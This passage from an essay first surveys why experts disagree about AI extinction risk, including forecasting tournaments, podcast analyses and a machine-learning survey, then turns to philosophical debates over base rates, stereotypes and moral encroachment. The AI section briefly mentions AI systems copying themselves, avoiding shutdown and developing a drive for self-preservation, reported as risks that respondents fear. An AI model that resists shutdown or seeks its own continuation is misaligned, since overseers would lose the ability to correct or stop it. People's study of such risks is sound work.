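The two groups largely agreed on how capable AI would become. Both gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics also tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that the arrival of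 a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

Those assumptions amount to a choice of reference class. Weeks of argument left the participants' priors largely unchanged, as one would expect if the base rate still matters after someone has examined the argument. The sceptics also gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, with some justification. If each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, there is only about a 60% chance that all ten are right. But a conclusion can still be true when a step in the argument for it is wrong. The sceptics also said they would change their minds if real systems showed dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown.

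The 2022 forecasting tournament changed few minds, even though it rewarded persuasive arguments. One explanation Karger and colleagues suggest is that people mostly look for support for what they already believe. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future, where mistakes would not soon embarrass them, but not about the near future. People in other fields often don't change their minds much either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34% of the scholars asked about adversarial collaborations described a change of belief. Another 24% reported none, and the researchers classed the answers of 41% as complicated.

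Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman podcast episodes released between 2018 and 2026. They then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if everything else were settled. On average, 40.1% of these were about causes, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about present facts and 11.1% about values.

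The AI researcher Yann LeCun is an optimist, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. One of their root disagreements is whether the historical record applies to AI at all. LeCun argues that people have developed countermeasures to new technologies throughout history, whereas Yampolskiy holds that an existential disaster allows no second chance.

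Koçak and colleagues did not judge whose reasoning was sound, and podcast guests are not a random sample of experts. Still, the study's results suggest that more evidence could help, because people can investigate causes and check forecasts.

### Familiarity and concern

Some warners believe that sceptics would worry more if they knew the arguments better. Evidence from Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, seems to support them. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 took part. About two thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

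Their beliefs formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that people can always switch off. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Concern about catastrophe extended beyond safety researchers. Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated.

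Many of Field's respondents knew little of the theory behind the warnings, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. This is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. People who knew the idea better were less likely to say that the risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% thought that we can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

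Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But a correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers, and it does not show that learning the arguments causes concern. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI risk, and people who find the first few papers unconvincing may stop. A survey about astrology would probably also find that the people who know its terms best are the most likely to believe in it. Joining a group of safety researchers could also both teach someone the vocabulary and make them more worried. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

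Field's survey included a small experiment that avoids this problem. Participants read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and one from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the passages significantly changed readers' beliefs. Only 87 people completed this stage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also cannot show what long study would do, because participants spent only a few minutes on a short text.

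Kestin and Soares found no significant correlation between familiarity with the arguments and estimates of risk before the Harvard event. That counts somewhat against the idea that learning the arguments makes people more concerned, but people with little interest in the danger probably didn't attend, and their absence could have hidden a correlation in the wider population. A better test would randomly assign people to study either both sides or something else for several weeks, then compare their estimates.

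## Gendler's dilemma between base rates and equal treatment

Most objections to base-rate discounting concern its accuracy, since the past cases may be too few, too different or badly chosen. A moral objection applies even when the figures are right. Judging an individual by the statistics of a group seems unfair to that individual, but ignoring the statistics seems to be bad reasoning. The philosopher Tamar Gendler argues in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* (2011) that people in a society divided by race cannot avoid both faults. She writes about race, not warnings, but notes that the same problem arises whenever people know a common way of classifying others and reject it.

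### The pilot and the historian

Gendler begins with a problem from a CIA book on intelligence analysis. During the Vietnam War, a fighter fires on an American reconnaissance plane at twilight, and the American pilot identifies the fighter as Cambodian. In tests, this pilot identified fighters correctly 80% of the time. But 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese and 15% are Cambodian. How likely is it that the fighter was Cambodian?

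Most people answer well above 50%, and many say about 80%. The correct answer is 41%. Out of 100 fighters, the pilot would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian ones, but he would also mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian. Only 12 of the 29 fighters he called Cambodian would really be Cambodian. People who answer 80% have ignored the base rate, which psychologists regard as a classic error.

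Her next example is a true story about the historian John Hope Franklin. In 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, Franklin gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington. He was its first black member and still one of very few, while nearly all of its many attendants were black. As he walked through the club, a white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Franklin told her patiently that a uniformed attendant might help her, and all the attendants were in uniform.

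The woman clearly made a mistake, but Gendler suggests that she wasn't neglecting base rates. A black man in that lobby was much more likely to be an employee than a member, perhaps likely enough to make her assumption rational even though he was wearing a suit.

This is too generous to her. Suppose 95 of every 100 black men in the club were staff, and only one in a hundred of the staff was out of uniform. Franklin's suit then lowers the chance that he was an attendant from 95% to about 16%. If attendants always wore uniforms, the chance was zero. The woman used the base rate but ignored much stronger evidence in front of her, which is the reverse of the error people make about the pilot.

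Gendler also plays a trick on her readers. She introduces Franklin as the author of *From Slavery to Freedom*, leaves the word "white" out of his account of the woman, and bets that readers worked out that he was black before she told them. Readers who did so too used an association between race and a role. The association gave the right answer in this case, although Gendler notes in a footnote that most books on American slavery are by authors who are not black.

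### The costs of knowing a stereotype

Gendler argues that simply knowing a stereotype harms people, even if they sincerely reject it. She calls the automatic response it triggers an "alief". Someone standing on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon may believe it is safe and still tremble. Similarly, someone who believes in racial equality may have associations that contradict that belief. Gendler describes three ways such associations make people know less or think less well.

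People are worse at recognising faces of other races than faces of their own. A 2001 review of nearly 40 studies, with more than 5,000 participants, found that people more often failed to recognise other-race faces they had seen and more often falsely recognised ones they had not. One explanation is that viewers use some of their limited attention to register a person's race, which leaves less for the details that distinguish one face from another.

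Stereotypes can also impair the performance of the people they describe, an effect known as stereotype threat. In 1995 Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson gave black and white students a hard half-hour verbal test. When the researchers presented it as a measure of intellectual ability, black students did worse than white students with similar earlier test scores. The gap disappeared when they presented it as a laboratory exercise in problem-solving.

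The third cost is mental fatigue. Jennifer Richeson and colleagues had white students talk to a black or a white person, then name the colours that words were printed in while ignoring the words' meanings. Students did worse on this test of self-control after talking to a black person, especially if they had associated black people with negative words on an earlier test. Gendler infers that they had tired themselves by suppressing those associations.

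Later research has weakened the evidence for the last two. In 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues reported that 23 laboratories, with more than 2,000 participants in total, had repeated a standard experiment on whether using self-control depletes it and found almost no effect. In 2018 Paulette Flore and colleagues looked for stereotype threat in the mathematics scores of about 2,000 Dutch secondary school students and found none. Neither team repeated the exact experiments Gendler cites, since the first did not study interracial contact and the second studied gender. But anyone who relies on these effects now needs better evidence than she had in 2011.

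### Forbidden base rates

A person might try to escape these problems by refusing to take in the statistics. Gendler's evidence that people do this comes from *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000). Participants read about an insurance executive deciding whether to sell home insurance in six towns. Fire or burglary damaged 10% of houses each year in three of the towns and less than 1% in the other three. Some participants also learned that the high-risk towns were 85% black and the low-risk towns 85% white.

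Participants who didn't know the towns' racial make-up mostly said that the executive should charge more in the high-risk towns. Those who knew it tended to insist on one price for everyone, political liberals most strongly. Tetlock and colleagues also found that racial egalitarians were the angriest at people who used the figures. They call statistics that people treat this way "forbidden base rates", and Gendler describes the reaction as self-censorship.

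Madva, in *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias*, doubts that the participants ignored anything. Nobody had told them that the aim was to maximise profit. Once race came up, many may have thought they were being asked how to avoid adding to an injustice. The liberals defended equal prices on openly moral grounds, without disputing the damage figures or arguing that equal prices would earn more money.

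This reading is better because a person can believe that a house has a 10% chance of damage and still think that its owner should pay the same as everyone else. Setting the price means deciding who should bear the risk, which is a separate question from how large the risk is. As a fairer test, Madva proposes telling participants to maximise profit and seeing whether they still disregard the figures when race is mentioned.

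### The sad conclusion

Gendler thinks that people who know accurate information about how traits differ between groups can ignore it, which is irrational, or take it in. If they take it in, they must either treat people differently because of their race or spend effort suppressing associations they reject. Her main example is crime. In the mid-1990s, black arrest rates for homicide were more than ten times white rates in 23 of the 80 largest American cities. She attributes the difference in crime rates to the country's history of racial injustice, and adds that black people are also disproportionately the victims. But in her view, a rational person who knows the figures must still expect different things of people of different races. Her "sad conclusion" is that living in such a society "appears to make it impossible to be both rational and equitable".

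The conclusion combines two claims. The first, about psychology, is that human minds cannot store these statistics without side effects. The second, about reasoning, is that even a perfect reasoner without side effects would have to judge individuals unequally. The failed replications cast doubt only on the first claim, which most of the philosophical replies also address.

### Replies about how minds work

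Some critics deny that Gendler has shown that racism harms the people who hold the biased associations. They argue that practice at self-control may strengthen it, that stereotype threat harms only the people whom the stereotype describes, and that poor recognition of faces comes from dividing people into insiders and outsiders, whatever their race. The point about faces is good, and Gendler's own evidence supports it, because people are also worse at remembering faces that they think belong to students of another university. The other two points are weaker. Controlling oneself can be tiring in the short run even if it strengthens self-control in the long run, and the harm of stereotype threat is relevant because Gendler set out to show that stereotypes harm everyone in a society, including the people they describe.

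Other critics argue that people can change their surroundings so that they keep the knowledge without triggering the associations. An employer who removes names from job applications still knows which groups are under-represented, but sees nothing that would trigger a stereotype. This works well when someone can hide the information in advance, but it does not help in a conversation and would not have helped the woman in the lobby.

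Madva argues that the problem is how readily stereotypes come to mind. People need to know about stereotypes, for example to recognise that an employer has rejected a candidate because of one, but that knowledge doesn't need to be their first thought. One remedy he suggests, which people can use anywhere, is a specific plan that links a cue to a response. In a video game where players must shoot only people holding guns, many players shoot unarmed black men more readily than unarmed white men. This bias shrank when players rehearsed the plan "If I see a gun, then I will shoot", which directed their attention to the gun, the only relevant cue.

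That largely answers the psychological claim, at least when race is irrelevant. When a stereotype is relevant, Madva says people should use it, and if doing so seems wrong, they may need to reconsider their goals. This advice works for insurance, where a company can choose fairness over profit, but it is less helpful to someone who only wants to know whether something is true.

Puddifoot (2017), in *Dissolving the epistemic/ethical dilemma over implicit bias*, argues that automatic stereotyping often makes people less accurate even when the stereotype reflects a real difference. It distorts memory. People who watched a film of a woman remembered her glasses better if they thought she was a librarian, and her beer better if they thought she was a waitress. It also distorts how people interpret events. In a 1976 experiment, 75% of participants judged an ambiguous shove to be violent when a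 black man shoved a white man, but only 17% did when a white man shoved a black man. A hiring panel that expects scientists to be men may therefore misread a female candidate's nervousness as ignorance, and lose more accuracy than the statistic could add.

Puddifoot accepts that a stereotype can help when people know little else about an individual, but thinks such cases are "few and far between". This is a judgement, because none of the experiments measures how often the distortion outweighs the benefit. The distortions come from how people use a base rate, so someone who wrote the figure down and did the arithmetic could avoid most of them.

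In medicine, ignoring a patient's group can also be unfair. Lead poisoning is hard to diagnose because its symptoms, such as headaches and poor memory, fit many other conditions. Puddifoot points out in *Stereotyping Patients* that a doctor may consider lead poisoning much sooner if they know the patient comes from a poor district with contaminated housing. Doctors owe their patients an accurate diagnosis, so using information about a patient's group, which seemed to threaten equal treatment, can be necessary for it.

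There may even be a purely intellectual reason to neglect some base rates. Munton (2023) argues in *Lost in (Modal) Space* that matching beliefs closely to the evidence helps people know how the world is but can make it harder for them to learn how it could be. For instance, someone who has seen hardly any women run laboratories may correctly predict the next director's sex but underestimate how many women could do the job.

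### Babic and Johnson King on priors and the cost of error

Babic and Johnson King deny that rationality requires the unequal judgement. In their university survey, 150 of the 500 women were faculty and the rest were administrative assistants, while 70% of the men were faculty and 30% were administrative assistants. A newspaper reader who previously knew nothing about the subject learns these figures, then meets Mary, a new neighbour who is about to start work at the local university. How confident should the reader be that Mary is on the faculty?

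Anyone who accepts Gendler's conclusion would say 30%. That answer assumes that if 30% of the women observed so far are faculty, and the reader knows nothing else of relevance, her credence for the next woman must be 0.3. Babic and Johnson King object that her credence also depends on her prior. If that is a Beta distribution with *a* imagined faculty members and *b* imagined assistants, her new credence is the mean of the updated distribution:

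credence that Mary is faculty = (*a* + 150) / (*a* + *b* + 500)

An estimate will match the observed frequency in every possible survey only if *a* and *b* are both zero. Those values do not give a proper probability distribution, because the total would be infinite instead of 1, so no coherent reasoner can follow the matching rule in every case. This point is correct, but it barely weakens Gendler's argument, because a reader who starts with one imagined faculty member and one imagined assistant arrives at 30.1%.

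The more important part of their reply is about how to choose the prior. A credence can be high when a claim is false or low when it is true, and one error may be worse than the other. A forecaster rightly thinks it worse to give a low probability to a tornado that comes than a high one to a tornado that doesn't. Likewise, the reader may think it worse to doubt that Mary is faculty when she is than to expect it when she isn't.

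For someone who thinks overrating Mary is as bad as underrating her, a credence of 0.5 carries the least risk, because the penalty for inaccuracy is the same whichever way the truth turns out. For someone who thinks underrating her is worse, the least risky credence is higher, 0.7 in Babic and Johnson King's example, so that person may choose a prior with a mean of 0.7 before seeing any evidence. Babic and Johnson King argue that this breaks no rule of rationality, and that treating the errors as equally bad is itself a moral position. They consider a person who insists on it here "a jerk", though not irrational.

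But the prior that brings their reader to 50% uses 300 imagined faculty members and 100 imagined assistants, so its mean is 0.75, not 0.7. With a mean of 0.7, she would need 500 imagined women to reach 50%, as many as the survey counted.

This slip points to a larger gap in the argument. The reader's attitude to error determines the centre of her prior but not how many imagined cases the prior is worth, and the result depends mostly on that number. The table shows her credence that Mary is faculty after surveys of different sizes, each finding that 30% of women are faculty.

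| Women surveyed | Prior of 1 faculty, 1 assistant | Prior of 7 faculty, 3 assistants | Prior of 300 faculty, 100 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| 50 | 31% | 37% | 70% |
| 500 | 30% | 31% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| 50,000 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The prior in the middle column has the mean of 0.7 that fits the reader's moral attitude, yet once she has read about 500 women, it leads to almost the same estimate as the supposedly neutral prior. She reaches 50% only if she was very confident beforehand, and the wish not to underrate Mary does not justify that confidence in someone who knew nothing about university employment.

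The bottom rows show the results for large samples. Babic and Johnson King accept that enough evidence will overcome any permissible prior, and say only that the considerate reader needs more of it. But many of the statistics that trouble Gendler come from censuses and other counts of whole populations. Babic and Johnson King also accept that if the reader knew that Mary was one of the 500 women in the survey, and nothing set her apart from the rest, the reader's credence would have to be exactly 0.3. They call this very rare, because anyone who meets Mary also learns where she lives and what she looks like. But those facts change the figure only if they are connected with her job.

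For large samples, they fall back on arguing that morality does not demand endless reluctance. Refusing ever to expect a woman to be an administrative assistant suggests there is something shameful about the job. People also cannot fight an injustice if they will not accept the figures that reveal it. This is a sensible reply to Gendler, but it questions what fairness requires and no longer depends on the choice of prior.

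People can also take account of the harm a mistake would do more simply, by changing how they act and leaving their credence alone. The tornado forecaster can put the chance at 10% and still sound the alarm, because a needless warning does much less harm than an unexpected tornado. The reader can likewise think it 30% likely that Mary is faculty and ask her what she will be doing at the university. If the true share of faculty is 30%, people who say 0.3 score better on average than people who say 0.5 on every measure of accuracy that Babic and Johnson King allow. Babic and Johnson King can fairly reply that a newspaper reader does not know the true share. Their argument is therefore most useful where evidence is scarce, and there it shows that no single credence is compulsory.

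### The dilemma for people who judge speakers

A similar conflict arises when a listener decides how much to believe someone. Gendler's pilot is a witness, and the base rate lowers the credence in his report from 80% to 41%. This does him no injustice, because the base rate describes the fighters in the area, not the pilots who report them. A listener can likewise doubt a warning of catastrophe because catastrophes are rare, without thinking less of the person who gives it.

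The dilemma arises when the base rate describes people like the speaker. Suppose the listener has not seen this pilot's test results, but knows that pilots in his squadron identify fighters correctly only 60% of the time. She should then put the chance that the fighter was Cambodian at 21%. If he is actually right 80% of the time, she believes his report about half as much as his own ability warrants, because of other pilots' mistakes. But if she ignores the squadron's record and treats all its pilots as 80% reliable, she will believe most of them far too readily.

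A listener who ignores how often a group's testimony is wrong therefore loses accuracy, while one who relies on that rate treats an individual as merely a member of the group. People who dismiss Coxon because of Ehrlich do the latter, though it is unclear whether the two men belong to the same group in any relevant sense. They may also lose accuracy in the way Puddifoot describes, as the Issues & Insights editorial may have done when it mistook Coxon's report of his colleagues' beliefs for his own prophecy.

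Moral considerations do not clearly favour the speaker, either. Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Moral Encroachment Under Moral Uncertainty*, discuss cases in which such considerations seem to push a belief in several directions, and a warning about AI looks like one of them. Disbelieving an honest warner may wrong him, and if he is right it endangers everyone else. Believing a mistaken one may lead governments to restrict people's work needlessly. A listener who wanted to adjust her prior to reflect the harm an error would do would first have to decide which error is worse.

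She can usually judge better by finding out more about the speaker. Once she has seen the pilot's own test results, the squadron's record hardly matters. She can also ask what Coxon saw at OpenAI and Anthropic, and read Hubinger's reasons for his estimate. But nobody has time to investigate everyone who raises an alarm. If she cannot test the pilot, the squadron's figure is the most accurate one she has, but using it may still be unfair to him.

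## Moral encroachment: whether moral considerations raise the evidence a belief needs

A listener who doubts a good pilot because of his squadron's record seems to reason well but treat him unfairly. Some philosophers deny that both can be true and defend moral encroachment, the view that moral considerations partly determine how much evidence a belief needs to be justified. If they are right, an unfair belief about someone can be unjustified even when the statistics make it probable, and Gendler's dilemma largely disappears.

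Part of the view's appeal is political. In *The Specter of Normative Conflict*, the philosopher Rima Basu cites Jennifer Saul's worry that Gendler's conclusion helps people who say that opponents of racism refuse to face facts. This worry is a reason to hope that moral encroachment is true, but not evidence that it is true.

### A threshold that can move

The traditional opposing view is evidentialism, which holds that a belief is justified if and only if it fits the believer's evidence. Basu, in *Radical Moral Encroachment*, points out that a belief can have some evidence behind it and still not have enough. Someone who thinks the Moon landing was a hoax can cite the lack of stars in the photographs, but that doesn't justify the belief. She therefore states the requirement as a threshold. A person may believe a claim p on evidence E only if

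P(p given E) ≥ t

where t is the lowest probability that is enough for belief. If a kettle has been on for two minutes, it has probably boiled, but the probability may still be below t. The whistle takes it above t.

The principle allows t to vary between beliefs. Suppose a waiter tells two diners he is fairly sure that no dish contains nuts, which makes it 0.95 probable. One diner dislikes nuts and needs a probability of 0.9, while the other could die from eating them and needs 0.999. Only the first may believe that no dish contains nuts, although both have the same evidence. Philosophers call this effect of practical stakes pragmatic encroachment, and defenders of moral encroachment say that moral stakes can also change t.

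An older argument from the philosophy of science supports moral encroachment. *A Tale of Two Doctrines* (Basu 2021) takes it from Richard Rudner, who observed in 1953 that scientists need more evidence to conclude that a drug with a lethal ingredient is safe than to conclude that a machine for stamping belt buckles works. Rudner argued that evidence alone cannot settle how much evidence is enough, because that depends on how bad a mistake would be. An evidentialist can reply that the scientist should report a probability and let someone else decide what to do. But people cannot keep track of a probability for everything they rely on, so they have to treat some questions as closed.

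### Agnes at the Social Club

Basu adapts Gendler's story of the historian John Hope Franklin, whom a woman at his club took for an attendant. In Basu's version, members and staff all wear tuxedos or dresses, so nobody can tell them apart by their clothes. The club has about 500 guests that night, 5 of them black, and 50 staff, all of them black. A member called Agnes sees a well-dressed black man and concludes that he works there. Since 50 of the 55 black people present are staff, she has a 91% chance of being right.

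People who hear there is a 90% chance of rain usually believe it will rain, and someone who planned a barbecue anyway would seem foolish. Basu argues that Agnes needs more evidence for her belief than they need for theirs, because she risks wronging the man by holding it.

Basu says that the moral objection to Agnes's belief would remain however high the required percentage, t, was set. If t were 0.95, the belief would pass in a club with 95 black staff and the same 5 black members. If t were 0.99, it would pass with 495 black staff. By contrast, someone who thinks 90% is too low for a belief about rain can ask for 95% or 99% until she is satisfied.

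This does not fit well with her own principle. If t is any fixed number below 1, a large enough staff will raise the probability above it. If no percentage is ever enough, something other than the threshold must be wrong with Agnes's belief. Basu could say that t rises with the percentage, because a club with 5 black members and 5,000 black staff is even more segregated. But she gives no reason to think that t would always stay above the probability.

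### Evidence produced by injustice

Basu argues that the moral stakes come from the history behind the figures. She writes that facts may not be racist, "but they may be products of racism". The club has few black members because it kept black people out, and mistaking a black member for a servant repeats that exclusion.

Basu compares two mistakes in books of photographs. A photographer includes a South Dakota ranch in a book about North Dakota ranches, and a historian includes a black family who were not poor in a book about black poverty in the 1930s. Both books are inaccurate, but she thinks only the historian has wronged anyone, by neglecting the extra care that beliefs about people require.

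Basu's hardest case is Nathaniel, a visitor from the North who likes to work out how well staffed southern clubs are. He counts every black person he sees as staff, including Franklin, and leaves believing the club had one employee for every ten guests. He knows that racism keeps black men from becoming members, which makes his inference more reliable. Basu accepts this but says the same racism is why he should have demanded more evidence, and that he wronged Franklin by not doing so.

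The evidence is no less accurate because it results from injustice, and its unjust origin does not always call for more caution. In Puddifoot's example, a doctor suspects lead poisoning because of where a patient lives. That evidence is also a product of injustice, but waiting for stronger evidence would harm the patient. So we cannot tell from the evidence's origin alone whether the threshold t should go up.

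### Moderate versions and the cost of error

In *The structure of moral encroachment*, Hirvelä (2023) distinguishes moderate from radical versions of the view. On moderate versions, which he attributes to Renée Bolinger and Sarah Moss among others, whether a belief is justified depends on the morality of the actions it would lead to. On radical versions, such as those of Basu and Mark Schroeder, it depends on the morality of the belief itself.

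Bolinger (2018), in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, writes about acceptance, which means taking a claim for granted and no longer considering that it might be false. People have to do this constantly, as when a shopper heads to the supermarket without considering whether it has burned down. Bolinger holds that a person's evidence is usually good enough to accept a claim if becoming certain of it would not change what she ought to do.

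Suppose Agnes saves one unit of trouble by handing her coat ticket to the man if he is staff, and does him c units of harm if he is a member. The odds that he is staff are 10 to 1, so handing it over is worthwhile only if c is below 10. If c is 20, she should hand it over if she is certain that he is staff, but at these odds she should find someone else, so her evidence is not good enough. In a club with 500 black staff, the odds would be 100 to 1, and she should hand it over even if c is 20. So on this version, unlike Basu's, a higher percentage can make the evidence good enough, unless the harm is so great that only certainty would do.

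A single mistake of this kind may be only a small insult. Bolinger argues that the harm comes from repetition. Many people infer low status from race, so the same individuals suffer the mistake in hotels, restaurants and offices, and lose chances to show their authority. Anyone who knows this has a stronger reason not to add to it. She compares a person who adds to it to one of Derek Parfit's thousand torturers, each of whom makes no perceptible difference to any victim's pain, though together they cause severe pain.

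Bolinger also uses repetition to explain a puzzle about courts. Suppose a bus injures someone in a town where the Blue Bus Company owns 90% of the buses. It seems wrong to hold the company liable on that figure alone. Yet if two companies each owned half the buses, a court could rely on a witness who is right 80% of the time. Bolinger argues that if courts relied on market share, Blue Bus would pay for every accident that lacked better evidence, whereas witnesses' errors would not all fall on one company. She adds that some evidence, such as testimony, can justify ignoring the chance of error because such evidence would not easily mislead, even if a statistic gives a higher probability.

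In two other cases, she thinks the assumption is harmless. In the first, a club member who wants a drink walks towards a man she takes for an attendant, knowing that all attendants wear nameplates and that she will see whether he has one before she speaks. She may assume that he is staff, because she would discover a mistake before it affected him. In the second, Franklin wears a staff uniform to a Halloween party at a club where all the staff are white, and a woman gives him her coat ticket. She is mistaken but does not wrong him, because he chose to wear a uniform with a well-known meaning, whereas nobody chooses their race as a signal.

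Moss proposes a rule of consideration. As Basu describes it, someone who uses statistics about a group to judge one of its members must keep in mind that this person may be an exception. This explains better than a threshold why a higher percentage might not help Agnes, since 5 black members among 5,000 black staff are still possible exceptions. But if people always had to keep that possibility open, they could never use statistics to settle even a harmless question about a person. Basu also asks why the rule should apply only to statistical evidence, and why judging a dog by its breed seems less objectionable than judging a person by their group. Her own answer is that beliefs can wrong people but not objects. Moss could say the same, though that would bring her closer to the radical version.

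### Beliefs that wrong people

Doxastic wronging means wronging a person by what one believes of them, apart from any action. Basu says such a wrong has three features: it is done to a particular person, it lies in the belief itself, and it depends on what the belief is about. In her example, from the television series *Grace and Frankie*, Grace reveals in an interview that she thinks one daughter has ruined the family company and the other is not the clever one. Grace offers to apologise for saying so, but her daughter Mallory answers that she is hurt by the belief itself.

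Hirvelä points out that whether a belief wrongs someone can't depend only on its content. If a recovering alcoholic tells his partner that he has been drinking, she doesn't wrong him by believing it. The same belief might wrong him if she had only seen a wine stain on his shirt. Hirvelä suggests that a belief wrongs someone because of both its content and the moral context in which a person holds it.

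Defenders of the view disagree about whether true beliefs can wrong people. Hirvelä reports that Schroeder and Moss say only false ones can. Schroeder tentatively proposes that a belief wrongs a person when it falsely diminishes them, for example by attributing something they achieved through hard work to family connections. Basu thinks true beliefs can also wrong people. When Nathaniel correctly counts a black waiter as staff, he has sorted the waiter by race, just as he sorted Franklin.

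Bolinger reaches a similar conclusion. She argues that a person who accepts a claim without enough evidence exposes someone else to a risk, and that being right by luck does not excuse her, just as getting home safely does not excuse a drunk driver. Bolinger sees the fault as recklessness, while Basu sees it as a failure to relate to someone as a person. Hirvelä considers the dispute fairly unimportant for justification, because the risk of wronging someone is enough to raise the standard of evidence before anyone knows whether the belief is true. The dispute matters more for the waiter, who has a complaint against Nathaniel on Basu's view but not obviously on Schroeder's.

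Schroeder also holds that any belief that wrongs someone is epistemically faulty, meaning that it falls short by the standards of knowledge and evidence. Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024), in *Morality Does Not Encroach*, respond with an invented case. King Cheng of Zhou, in ancient China, had to fight for the throne, but conspirators forged the records, and a historian reads that he succeeded his father easily. The historian's belief falsely diminishes Cheng, but it is surely justified if the manuscripts are excellent. This is a convincing counterexample to Schroeder's proposal, because better manuscripts would make the belief more reasonable without making it less diminishing.

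Basu and Schroeder wrote in 2019 that no belief can be both epistemically permissible and a doxastic wrong, but by 2021 Basu accepted that a belief can be both. She compares this to a case where scientists test a drug to a suitably high standard and are justified in thinking it safe, but the drug still kills people. Likewise, someone can meet the raised threshold for evidence and still wrong the person the belief is about.

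She also suggests, without much confidence, that a belief might wrong someone because it is true. When someone publishes a victim's private details online, a stranger who looks up the victim's name may invade the victim's privacy by learning the facts. If this is a wrong, the stranger has a reason not to look, but requiring more evidence for the belief cannot prevent the wrong, since stronger evidence would only make the invasion worse.

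### When the wrong is not believing

So far, raising the threshold has protected people from unfair beliefs. But when a woman says that someone has sexually assaulted her, not believing her may wrong her. If high stakes always raised t, her listener would need unusually strong evidence to believe her, which Basu considers inappropriate. Basu concludes that moral stakes can also lower t. They do so here because people have long discounted such testimony.

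She doubts that any general principle can say when t should rise and when it should fall. This is a serious gap, because without a principle a listener can move the threshold whichever way gives the answer he already prefers. Basu acknowledges the worry that people could manipulate such standards. The woman's report is also about the man she accuses, so believing her may be fair to her but wrong him.

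Assessing the evidence correctly often solves the problem without moving the threshold for belief. Suppose a certain kind of report is true 90% of the time, but listeners treat it as if it were true only 60% of the time. They can correct the injustice by using the 90% figure. They would need a lower threshold only if 90% were still too low for belief.

Basu also considers the objection that people would have to walk on "epistemic eggshells" around members of disadvantaged groups, and that this could itself be unfair. She is inclined to accept this consequence because she thinks morality is demanding and remedies for past unfairness can look unfair.

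### Explaining the cases without encroachment

Georgi Gardiner argues that prejudiced beliefs usually fail by ordinary standards of evidence. In a passage that Osborne quotes in *What do we epistemically owe to each other?*, Gardiner notes that people overestimate patterns and generalise from small, biased samples. Defenders of encroachment therefore need an example of an immoral belief that has none of these faults, and she thinks they have not found one.

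Gardiner also argues, as Basu reports it, that the woman in the lobby went wrong by ignoring a relevant alternative, namely that Franklin was a member. An alternative can be relevant because it is true or because it is a common source of error. Basu replies with a variation in which the woman, Agnes, meets a man who really is staff. The alternative is then false, and because the club is so segregated, it is not a common source of error either. Basu thinks Agnes should still consider that the man might be a member, because it would be racist not to.

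Gardiner does not need that explanation when the belief is 91% likely to be true, because a 1 in 11 chance of being wrong is worth considering on any subject. The reply is stronger for a club where the chance is 1 in 1,000, but in that case it is also less obvious that Agnes's belief is unjustified and not only hurtful.

Osborne applies a similar strategy to Basu's example of Mark, who has not had a drink for eight months. He comes home from a reception smelling of wine that someone else spilled on him, and his partner Maria concludes that he has been drinking. Basu says Mark can expect better of her. Osborne answers that Maria has overlooked evidence she already has, since she knows how much Mark values staying sober.

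To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Maria should have given Mark a 2% chance of drinking at the reception, and that half of those who drink come home with wine on their sleeves, compared with 5% of those who do not. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the stain should raise her estimate to 17%, and her belief that he drank is unjustified on the evidence alone. But in Hirvelä's version, the partner has relapsed many times. If the starting chance is one in three, the same stain raises it to 83%, and weighing all the evidence no longer rules out believing that he drank.

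For such cases, Osborne proposes that morality governs regard (how people see and value each other) rather than belief. His example is Jim, who mistakes a fellow guest at a conference dinner for a waiter because of their skin colour. Even if the statistics support Jim's belief, he must still see the guest as someone who deserves respect. Morality may also require him to look for more evidence, check the evidence he has more carefully, or refrain from acting. These last requirements apply to what Jim does, so they don't change how much evidence his belief needs.

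This explains most of what people find wrong in the examples. It is less convincing for beliefs that are incompatible with respect, such as the belief that members of some race deserve less respect. Osborne answers that the evidence for such beliefs is always flawed in some way, but he concedes that this is an open empirical question.

### What encroachment would do to justification

According to Hirvelä, one consequence of moral encroachment would be that a belief deduced from justified beliefs is not always justified itself. Suppose Laura learns that her partner wore a white shirt to a reception. A reliable friend then tells her that the only person there in a white shirt was drinking wine. Laura is justified in believing both statements, but on the radical view she might wrong her partner by concluding that her partner was drinking wine, and that belief would then be unjustified.

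This example is less damaging than it looks, because any threshold below 1 causes trouble for arguments with two or more premises, even if morality has nothing to do with belief. If two independent premises each have a probability of 0.95, the chance that both are true is about 0.90, which may be below the threshold.

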